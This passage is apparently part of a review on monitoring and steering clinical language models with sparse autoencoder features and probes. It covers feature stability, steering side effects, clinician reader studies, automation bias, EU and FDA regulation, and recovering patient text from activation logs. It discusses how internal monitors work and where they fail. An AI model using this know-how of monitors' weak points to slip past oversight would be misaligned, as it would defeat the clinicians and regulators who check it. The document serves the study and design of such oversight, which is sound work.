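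An average like this hides large differences between features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as a match when their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing even four times as many unstable features as stable ones did far less damage to the model's predictions.

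An unstable feature may still carry information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. One dictionary might have features for "small pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax", and another for "left pneumothorax" and "right pneumothorax". Both would contain the information, but an audit that cites one feature by number couldn't be repeated with the other dictionary. Training a handful of SAEs and keeping the features that recur is a practical safeguard. A new dictionary that the team built from the most stable features of many runs explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

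A feature's causal role can also depend on the SAE it comes from. Cho and colleagues compared two SAE families on Gemma 3 1B. Ablating single-word features had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with one family, but in only 9 of 26 with the other. They recommend repeating ablation tests whenever the SAE family changes.

A clinic can use the same dictionary at a second hospital, but it has to measure the feature's precision and sensitivity again on that hospital's cases. It should also measure them separately for men and women, for each age group and for each scanner. Each measurement needs many confirmed cases. If the feature is active on 20 of 30 pneumothoraces at the new hospital, its true sensitivity could be from about 49% to 81%. If it is active on 200 of 300, the range narrows to about 61% to 72%. A clinic that tests the feature on only 30 women with pneumothorax could miss a substantial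 difference in sensitivity between women and men.

A direction may represent something else after a model update, as Chopra's fine-tuning experiment suggests. The clinic can keep a fixed set of labelled cases and run it through each new version. If the developer has trained a new dictionary, the clinic would have to find the new feature that is active on the same cases, then repeat the ablation and the random controls. An update fails if no feature, or small group of features, meets the original standard.

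### Comparison with a probe or a prompt

A feature can pass all of these tests and still not be worth using if a simpler tool works as well. For monitoring, the main alternative is a probe on the raw activations. A fair comparison tests both on the same new cases, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms. If, at ten false alarms each, the feature detects 67% of pneumothorax cases and the probe detects 80%, the hospital should use the probe.

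The hospital needs labelled cases to measure the feature's sensitivity, and it could use some of them to train a probe. This weakens a common argument for features, which is that they don't need labelled examples. Features are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to label. The title of a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, cited by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones.

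Results from clinical and general models mostly support this division. On the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, the original activations predicted death better than SAE features did. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing error detector that selects features by their direct effect on the answer. The adapted detector had an AUROC of 0.775, but the same kind of classifier built on randomly chosen active features reached 0.761, so careful selection added very little.

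Comparisons for steering should include the most effective written instruction the developer can find, tested on the same cases. In the race audit, for example, such an instruction reduced the gap on more tasks than ablation did. Steering has to achieve more than the instruction with the same amount of unwanted change, or achieve the same effect with less unwanted change.

### Side effects of steering

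Steering can alter behaviour unrelated to its target, including a model's safety behaviour, so a developer has to test the steered model on tasks that steering should not affect. For a model that drafts X-ray reports, these could include measurements, the side of the body and findings other than the target. For one that answers patients, they should include drug doses, advice on urgency and the model's existing safety tests. The developer sets a separate limit for each before testing, because an average over all tasks could hide a rise in a rare but dangerous error.

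The tests should also use many kinds of input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of steering varies with the wording of the prompt and can even be the opposite of the one intended. For example, an edit that helps with formal reports might do harm with short ward notes.

A more sensitive measure compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after the edit:

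KL = Σ p ln(p / p')

Here p is the probability of a token before the edit and p' is its probability afterwards. If the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and that of "small" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If no probabilities change, KL is 0. KL can reveal a shift before the written answer changes. But it counts intended and unintended changes together, so it works best on cases where the edit should have no effect.

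Developers may be able to estimate this shift before making the edit. For 303 feature ablations in a small language model, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.997 between predicted and measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 when using the feature's strength alone as the predictor. This estimate could help rule out disruptive edits early, but it doesn't show whether the words that become more likely are dangerous.

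Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure side effects inside the model. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in a model's other features:

damage = average of (f · (h' − h))²

Here h and h' are the activations before and after steering, and f is the direction of a feature that should stay the same. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0), and the protected features are (0.8, 0.6) for fluid around the lung and (0, 1) for a pacemaker. Adding (0.5, 0) to h raises the target feature by 0.5 and the fluid feature by 0.4 but leaves the pacemaker feature unchanged, so the damage is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08. Adding (0.5, −0.2) also raises the target feature by 0.5, but it changes the fluid feature by 0.28 and the pacemaker feature by −0.2, which lowers the damage to about 0.06.

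The team's method, COAST, searches for the least damaging edit that achieves a chosen change in the target without changing the activation's length. Nobody can list all the features of a real model, so COAST estimates the damage from editing along each direction by measuring how strongly ordinary activations vary along it. On the language model Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on six benchmarks tended to fall as the estimated damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each. COAST reduced the loss of performance on unrelated tasks and raised the cost of running the model by 0.9% to 4%.

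This way of estimating the penalty for a change could be a weakness in medicine. A direction for a rare finding hardly affects ordinary activations, so COAST would give a change to it a small penalty. Nguyen and colleagues allow developers to estimate the penalties from text in their own field, or to give chosen features more weight. A hospital could give extra weight to findings that must not disappear from a report, such as a pneumothorax, if it has features or probes that detect them reliably.

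A simpler way to limit side effects is to steer only the cases a monitor flags. If steering causes an unwanted change in 5% of reports, steering all of a set of 10,000 reports would affect about 500. Steering only 300 flagged reports would affect about 15, if the rate is the same among them. However, cases the monitor misses would go uncorrected, so its sensitivity also limits how many errors steering can correct.

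## Testing whether monitoring helps clinicians

A monitor that flags the right cases will improve care only if clinicians notice its alerts, act on the correct ones, dismiss the rest and still have time for their other patients. Vankadaru, Mishra, Basu and their colleagues tested their probes on stored questions and cases, and no clinician acted on an alert, so their results can't show whether alerts would lead to better decisions.

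### Features beside the patient's record

*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would show clinicians the most active features beside the model's output during everyday work, either in the health record or in a separate program. The software would present the features as a flowchart or short text, with the source of the information and how uncertain it is. The paper reports no test of this proposal with clinicians.

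In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure. The active features represent fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart on an X-ray, congestive heart failure and Xarelto. They write that these features raise suspicion of heart failure but don't confirm it. The output would be more meaningful if features for raised NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) and for weak pumping on an ultrasound were also active.

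However, a clinician could look up the blood test and the ultrasound directly. The features describe the model rather than the patient, so one for raised NT-proBNP might be active only because the notes mention the test. The Xarelto feature is weak support for the diagnosis because patients take this blood thinner for several other conditions. Metzger and colleagues accept this limit and call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". A better use is to investigate known errors. If a model recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, an auditor could check whether the model represented the allergy at all.

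The paper also suggests that physicians could amplify features to make a model follow a guideline or their own preferences, and that this should give them more control than a prompt. The evidence so far favors prompts, since written instructions reduced racial gaps on more tasks than ablation did.

### When physicians label a feature differently

Metzger and colleagues want physicians to label the features, and expect them to disagree. Suppose a feature is active for "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) and another "unstable angina". In both, too little blood reaches the heart muscle, but only a heart attack damages it enough to raise troponin clearly. If two hospitals chose different labels, their clinicians would see different warnings for the same activation.

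Testing the feature on confirmed cases of each condition can settle some of these disagreements, but others will remain because the feature responds to both conditions. Metzger and colleagues recommend that physicians practise on shared examples with a written guide and record the reason for each label. They would keep every physician's label instead of only the winning one, and have a senior physician decide only the cases that stay ambiguous. They would also give more weight to physicians whose labels are consistent, although a physician can be consistently wrong.

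The paper also asks developers to report how well the physicians agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of features on which two physicians agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each physician decides that 10 of 100 features represent an emergency, but only three features are on both lists. They also agree that 83 features don't represent an emergency, so p_o is 0.86. p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. κ is low because the physicians mostly disagree about which features should trigger an alert, even though they agree on 86% of all features.

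### What a dictionary costs

Metzger and colleagues estimate that training an SAE on tens of billions of activations takes 500 to 3,000 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). At $2–4 an hour, they put the cost of one SAE at $1,000–4,000, and the cost of trying several sizes and sparsity levels at more than $10,000. However, a single 3,000-hour run at $4 an hour would cost $12,000. A 1,000-hour run uses 300–400 kWh of electricity, which corresponds to 120–160 kg of carbon dioxide.

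A hospital might pay much less, since Bouzid and colleagues trained the MAIRA-2 dictionary on only 34.7 million activations. The physicians' time could cost more than the computing. If three physicians each spent two minutes on each of the 16,299 features the MAIRA-2 team named, they would need about 1,630 hours in total. Metzger and colleagues propose sharing the work between institutions, which would also bring in a wider range of opinion. A hospital could also have physicians label only the features it intends to use, which would take two hours for 20 features at the same pace.

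### Do explanations improve decisions?

Critics argued in 2021 that the available explainable AI methods were unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as supporters expected. Few good studies have tested this with clinicians since then. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, only eight studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, so the prediction may have helped but the explanation added little or nothing.

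Written explanations have a larger effect, which depends on their format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis by itself, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each group's gain in accuracy over the radiologists who worked alone, and how often its members agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong.

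| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Gain in radiologists' accuracy | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw no explanation. Their advantage over the no-explanation group may come partly from GPT-4, which got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all three formats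 were equally right or wrong. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per group, and the cases differed between groups.

Overall accuracy in this study is a poor measure of how well radiologists detected the model's errors. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists could have raised their scores just by agreeing with it more often. A study of a monitor should therefore report results separately for cases where the model is wrong. A display of active features would be another format, and its effect could resemble that of the reasoning or that of the list of five.

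### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews research on it, including a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms after showing them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop might be smaller with a real product that radiologists could get to know over time.

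Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the drop could be larger still among those who read the advice.

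Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Clinicians could ignore an accurate monitor in the same way.

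*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. This is a particular concern for features, because a clinician can check a claim about an X-ray by looking at the image but has no way to check what a direction in activation space represents.

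Researchers also can't find out whether clinicians rely on AI too much just by asking them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, most participants said firmly that they made the decisions themselves, but three recalled cases in which a model's output risked influencing them strongly.

Results from real care are less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors did not copy its assessments. But doctors can follow advice without copying its wording, and the comparison did not test how they responded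 to a wrong assessment.

### A traffic light for each case

One trial has tested something close to a monitor, though its signal did not come from a model's internals. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

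This is evidence that a warning on individual cases can improve decisions. A probe could supply the rating instead of the three models, and would cost less to run if the hospital had access to the activations. But the physicians received the reminder and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show how much the light contributed. Seeing any warning might also have made them more careful. The trial could have tested this by including a group that saw lights unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Half the advice in the trial was also wrong, whereas in a clinic where errors are rare, most alerts would be false.

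### What clinicians want to know

An alert also has to give clinicians information they can use. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalyses 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output within their existing work, while the experts placed more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty in AI output.

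Eight clinicians in one country can't represent the profession, and the interviews were about decision-support systems in general. Other clinicians may want more technical detail. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used written scenarios, physicians valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. But a medical mechanism, such as how a blocked artery causes jaw pain, differs from a mechanism inside a model.

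For the patient with the aching jaw, an alert that reads "heart-attack feature: 8.2" would leave the nurse to work out what to do. An alert that reads "Possible heart attack: jaw pain and sweating since breakfast. Call the patient now" would give her an action to take and a reason she can check in the message. The feature's number and strength could go into a log for auditors. Someone must also decide who receives the alert at night and what the nurse should do if she disagrees with it.

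### Four studies a monitor would need

A hospital could test a monitor in four stages, starting with those that can't affect patients.

| Study | Question | Comparison | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test at outside hospitals | Does the monitor find errors in records from hospitals that had no part in building it? | Simpler detectors, such as a classifier that uses only the text | Errors flagged and false alerts, at a threshold fixed in advance |
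| Silent running on live cases | Does it flag errors that clinicians miss? | Clinicians' usual decisions, made without alerts | Missed errors flagged, alerts per day, delay before each alert |
| Reader study | Do clinicians decide better with the alert? | Similar cases without an alert, or with an uninformative one | Errors caught, correct decisions overturned, time per case, alerts ignored |
| Randomised trial | Does care improve? | Clinics that work without alerts | Errors that reach patients, harm, unnecessary care, staff time, alerts ignored |

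Several guidelines list what researchers should report at each stage. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include the first two stages if the monitor's task is to detect a condition or an error. TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. DECIDE-AI applies when clinicians first use a system in live care on a small scale, a useful step before a large trial. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a randomised trial and CONSORT-AI its results. Under CONSORT-AI, for example, researchers should state which version of the AI system they used. A monitor's version should include its probe or dictionary and its threshold. These guidelines make a study easier to judge but don't set a standard the monitor has to meet.

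### Silent running

During silent running, the software computes alerts on live cases but does not show them to the care team. This reveals practical faults that tests on stored data can miss, such as an alert that arrives after the nurse has sent the reply. It also shows which errors clinicians catch without the alerts. If a monitor flags 54 hazardous drafts and clinicians correct 40 of them without seeing the alerts, showing the alerts could have prevented at most 14 errors.

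To count the errors that the monitor misses, reviewers also need to read drafts that it didn't flag. Suppose 852 of 1,000 drafts have no alert, and six of those 852 are hazardous. If reviewers read a random 200 of the unflagged drafts, they would find no hazardous ones about one time in five, and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing. To make this less likely, they would have to read most of the unflagged drafts or collect cases for longer. Reviewers should also work quickly and have a way to contact the care team, since they may find a dangerous reply in time to correct it.

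### The reader study

In a reader study, clinicians work through prepared cases with and without the alert. The share of errors they catch with the monitor is

C = s·a + (1 − s)·u

Here s is the monitor's sensitivity, a is the share of flagged errors that clinicians catch, and u is the share of unflagged errors that they catch. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the monitor flags 54 of the 60 hazardous ones. Suppose clinicians would catch 40 of the 60 without help. If they catch 46 of the 54 flagged drafts but 2 of the other 6, because the lack of an alert reassures them, they catch 48, which gives the team a sensitivity of 80%, compared with 90% for the monitor. If false alerts make clinicians so impatient that they catch only 37 of the 54, the total falls to 39, one fewer than without the monitor.

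Reassurance may affect clinicians' confidence before it affects their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents reading mammograms, some residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Reader studies should therefore record confidence as well as decisions, especially when the monitor does not flag a case that contains an error.

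The study also needs several comparison conditions, and could follow the design of *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). In that study, intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses with patient data only, with information from other doctors, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation. Each doctor worked in all four conditions with different patients, so differences in skill between doctors could not explain the results. A monitoring study could compare no alert, an alert from the probe, an alert from a text classifier, and random alerts at the same rate. If random alerts helped as much as the probe's, the benefit would come from making clinicians slow down.

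If the alert names a feature, the test should include some deliberately wrong names. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the reasons attached to insulin-dose recommendations, had experts confirm the new reasons were implausible, and showed them to clinicians without warning. Clinicians who trust a nonsensical reason as much as a correct dose are not using the explanation to check the advice.

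The timing of the alert could matter too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed their own view but did little for those who had. An alert on a finished draft might come too late if the clinician has already read the draft and agreed with it. Written cases are a poor test of timing because they present all the information at the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that most randomised evidence on AI diagnostic support comes from such static cases or structured tasks.

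Adding extra hazards to the test set causes a further problem when clinicians take part, because those who see an error in every second case will probably be more alert than they would be at work.

### The randomised trial

Benefits found in a small study can disappear in a larger one. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six tools built into health records to encourage doctors to follow a guideline on treating older adults with diabetes. The designers interviewed clinicians and refined the tools with them. Adherence improved by about 5.1 percentage points at two pilot clinics, but the randomised trial that followed found no benefit.

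A trial of a monitor should assign whole clinics to work with or without alerts. If each nurse saw alerts for only some patients, she might learn what triggers them and apply this to her other patients, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Reviewers should look for errors the same way in both groups, without knowing which clinics had alerts. If only an alert prompted a review, the clinics with the monitor would appear to make more errors.

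Assigning clinics instead of patients requires many more cases, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clinics. In the reader-study example, clinicians missed 20 hazards per 1,000 drafts without the monitor and 12 with it. A trial that assigned drafts individually would need about 3,850 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 500 drafts per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, D is about 6, so each group would need about 23,000 drafts from nearly 50 clinics. Reviewers would have to check every draft for errors. Measuring an outcome that records already capture, such as the time from a patient's message to emergency treatment, could reduce the number of reviews, but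 it would cover only some of the errors.

The results of a successful trial apply to the monitor and clinics as they were during the trial. Metzger and colleagues therefore recommend audits after deployment on patients and notes unlike those in the training data, including checks that need no new labels. A check without new labels could show that alerts had doubled since a hospital changed its note template. Clinicians would still have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged cases to find out whether the extra alerts were right.

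## Regulation and access to model internals

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to read a clinical model's activations. Both ask for safeguards that internal monitoring might help provide, such as a way for clinicians to notice errors. Several of the relevant rules are still in draft or don't apply yet. Hospitals that buy access to a closed model can't read its activations.

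### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A clinical model is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, or a safety component of such a device. Four articles matter most for monitoring and auditing.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | How internal signals might help |
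|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Hospitals can interpret the output and use it properly | An audit might reveal a limitation to state in the instructions, such as reliance on a note template |
| 14, human oversight | Staff can notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the output | A probe might flag doubtful answers |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system is accurate enough for its purpose and performs consistently | An audit might find a shortcut before it causes errors at another hospital |
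| 72, monitoring after sale | The developer collects and analyses performance data for as long as the system is in use | A jump in alerts might reveal a change in patients or notes |

Barbosa and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe any form of explanation, such as heat maps or SHAP. So a developer could rely on accuracy tests, clear instructions and regular review of sampled cases. Showing clinicians a list of active features might not satisfy Article 14, because the list may not help them notice a wrong answer.

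These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

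Triage models may have to comply earlier, because emergency patient triage is on a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027. A triage model that is also a medical device falls into both groups. The Omnibus clarifies that the developer of such a model should follow the assessment procedure in device law, but a cautious developer would plan for the 2027 date.

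The AI Act applies alongside the EU's existing laws on medical devices and laboratory tests. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal protection. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed a revision of device law that would amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing from before the Omnibus was adopted, the proposal would make device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

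Under the Omnibus, a monitor could itself be a safety component, depending on whether its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A probe sold to catch dangerous drafts seems to meet this test, while one sold only to save staff time doesn't. Developers may therefore have a reason to describe a safety monitor as an efficiency tool.

### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it is a medical device. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt, and the FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also use ordinary medical information, support clinicians' judgement instead of giving commands, and let clinicians independently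 review the basis of each recommendation.

A model that drafts reports from X-rays fails the first condition. For a model that reads text, the fourth condition is the most relevant to model internals. The guidance calls for a summary of the general approach that lets clinicians understand the basis of the recommendation, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026). A developer can therefore qualify without explaining any activations. The same test applies whether or not the software uses AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026).

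An internal audit could help to fill this gap, because a written reason can be medically sound and still leave out what changed the answer, as in Ahsan and Wallace's race experiment.

Urgency also counts against an exemption, because clinicians with little time may accept advice without checking it. A plain alert such as "Possible heart attack: call the patient now" is urgent and close to a command, so it is more likely than a feature score to make the software a regulated device.

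The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should document when they apply to sell AI software that is a medical device, and how they should manage its risks throughout its life. The FDA's website still marked this guidance as a draft in July 2026, and the final version, which would not be binding, is on the lower-priority "B-list" of the agency's agenda.

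In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes models that write text. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't set out what the agency expects of developers. Comments are due by 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy may be months or years away.

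According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help to monitor devices after sale. It recognises that such tools would need their own evaluation, and the same should apply to a probe that monitors a model's internal features.

The other question is whether stronger monitoring after a model goes on sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Probes often do much worse on new data, so they would be weak grounds for accepting that uncertainty until developers had tested them at the hospitals where they would run.

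### Does a new probe or steering layer change the device?

Under existing US rules, a manufacturer usually needs a new clearance to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, but it can document smaller changes itself. How these rules apply to monitoring and steering is an open question. The table compares four possible changes.

| Change | Effect on the model's output | What the developer would need to retest |
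|---|---|---|
| Retrain a probe that only raises alerts | None | Errors caught and false alerts |
| Lower the alert threshold | None | False alerts and staff workload |
| Add a steering layer | May change for every patient | The target error and tasks that should stay the same |
| Update the model that the probe reads | May change for every patient | The device and the probe |

A steering layer should count as a change to the model, even though the weights stay the same, because it alters what clinicians read. New prompts also leave the weights unchanged, and the FDA's discussion paper includes them, along with guardrails and document retrieval, among the updates after which a developer could retest the device. Retraining a probe can change which patients a nurse calls first, even though it doesn't alter the text.

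One way to handle such updates is a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes what a developer will change and how it will assess each change, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The National Law Review reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

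A plan could, for example, let a developer retrain a probe every three months on newly labelled drafts and install the new version only if its sensitivity stayed at 90% on a fixed test set. The test set would need about 250 hazardous drafts to give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Steering is harder to plan for because its side effects are hard to predict. Hall Render notes that developers may similarly be unable to specify updates to the underlying model fully in advance. If another company supplies that model, the developer may not know it has changed. The FDA is asking how developers could detect such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

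The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a hospital adds its own steering layer to a high-risk device, that change could qualify, in which case the hospital would take on the developer's legal duties.

Products already on the market come under the Act's new duties only if their design changes substantially after the deadline. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's guide, points out that the regulation doesn't clarify what counts as substantial. Adding a safety monitor to an old product in 2029 might therefore bring the whole product under these duties, which could discourage developers from adding one.

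### Should regulators require interpretability?

Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for evidence that interpretability tools let people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent design is enough. They distinguish understanding what a model represents from being able to use that understanding to correct its mistakes.

The paper's triage study only partly supports this distinction. No clinician used the probe or the steering, so the study doesn't show whether people could have caught the errors with either tool. The paper also says that current rules are based on the idea that interpretability enables correction. Article 14 does expect staff to detect and address anomalies, but they could do so without seeing inside the model.

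Regulators have good reasons not to require a particular technique. A rule that required SAE features would favour a method whose features often change between training runs and whose labels can be wrong. It could also stop hospitals from using simpler tools that work better, such as a written instruction. Developers might also comply by displaying features that nobody uses.

Rules that don't specify a method also have a weakness, since a developer might claim to support human oversight with a heat map that doesn't help anyone find errors. Regulators could instead ask developers who make this claim to report how many errors clinicians catch with and without the tool, and how many correct answers they wrongly change. Reader studies and trials can measure this for any technique, including those that don't use the model's activations.

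### Who can read the activations

A hospital that uses a hosted closed model receives only the model's output, so the hospital's own checks have to rely on that output. Only the company running the model can monitor its activations.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can record activations, train its own probes and repeat published tests. It also decides when to update the model. The main drawbacks are cost and responsibility. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Brussels pilot, has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than a single typical graphics processor can hold. The hospital would also need staff to maintain the probes and retest them after every update.

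If the developer runs the monitor, the hospital needs no special equipment, and the developer can update the probe together with the model. The hospital can also test the alerts from outside, for example by submitting 1,000 of its own messages that clinicians have already labelled and counting the missed hazards and false alerts. But it can't ablate a feature or compare it with random ones, so it has to trust the developer's account of what the monitor detects.

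A developer could also let hospitals supply their own probes without releasing the model's weights. The hospital would send the probe's weights w and constant b, and the developer would return only the score, σ(w·h + b), where h is the model's activation. This would still reveal some of the model's internals. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first number in the activation and 0 on all the others gives a score from which that number is easy to calculate. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a hospital could reconstruct all of it with 4,096 such probes, one for each number. A developer that wanted to keep its activations secret would have to limit the number of probes.

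Outside auditors could run the tests that a hospital can't, if the developer gave them confidential access. From 2028, the AI Act will let the independent bodies that assess high-risk devices ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only if they need them to assess the device and have exhausted other reasonable ways to check it. An assessor with the parameters could compute the model's activations, though the findings would apply only to the version tested.

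The FDA is considering a more limited arrangement, in which a company that makes a general model could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file about it. Medical device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. According to Hall Render, the file could include known failures, results for different patient groups, safety guardrails and planned updates. The company could also add test results for its internal monitors. Hospitals wouldn't necessarily see the file, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

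### Patient data in activation logs

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Someone with the model's weights and a log of activations could try every possible first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and then repeat this for each later token. Qwen 2.5 7B has 152,064 possible tokens, so reconstructing a 200-token message would take at most about 30 million attempts, which a modern graphics processor could probably complete within hours.

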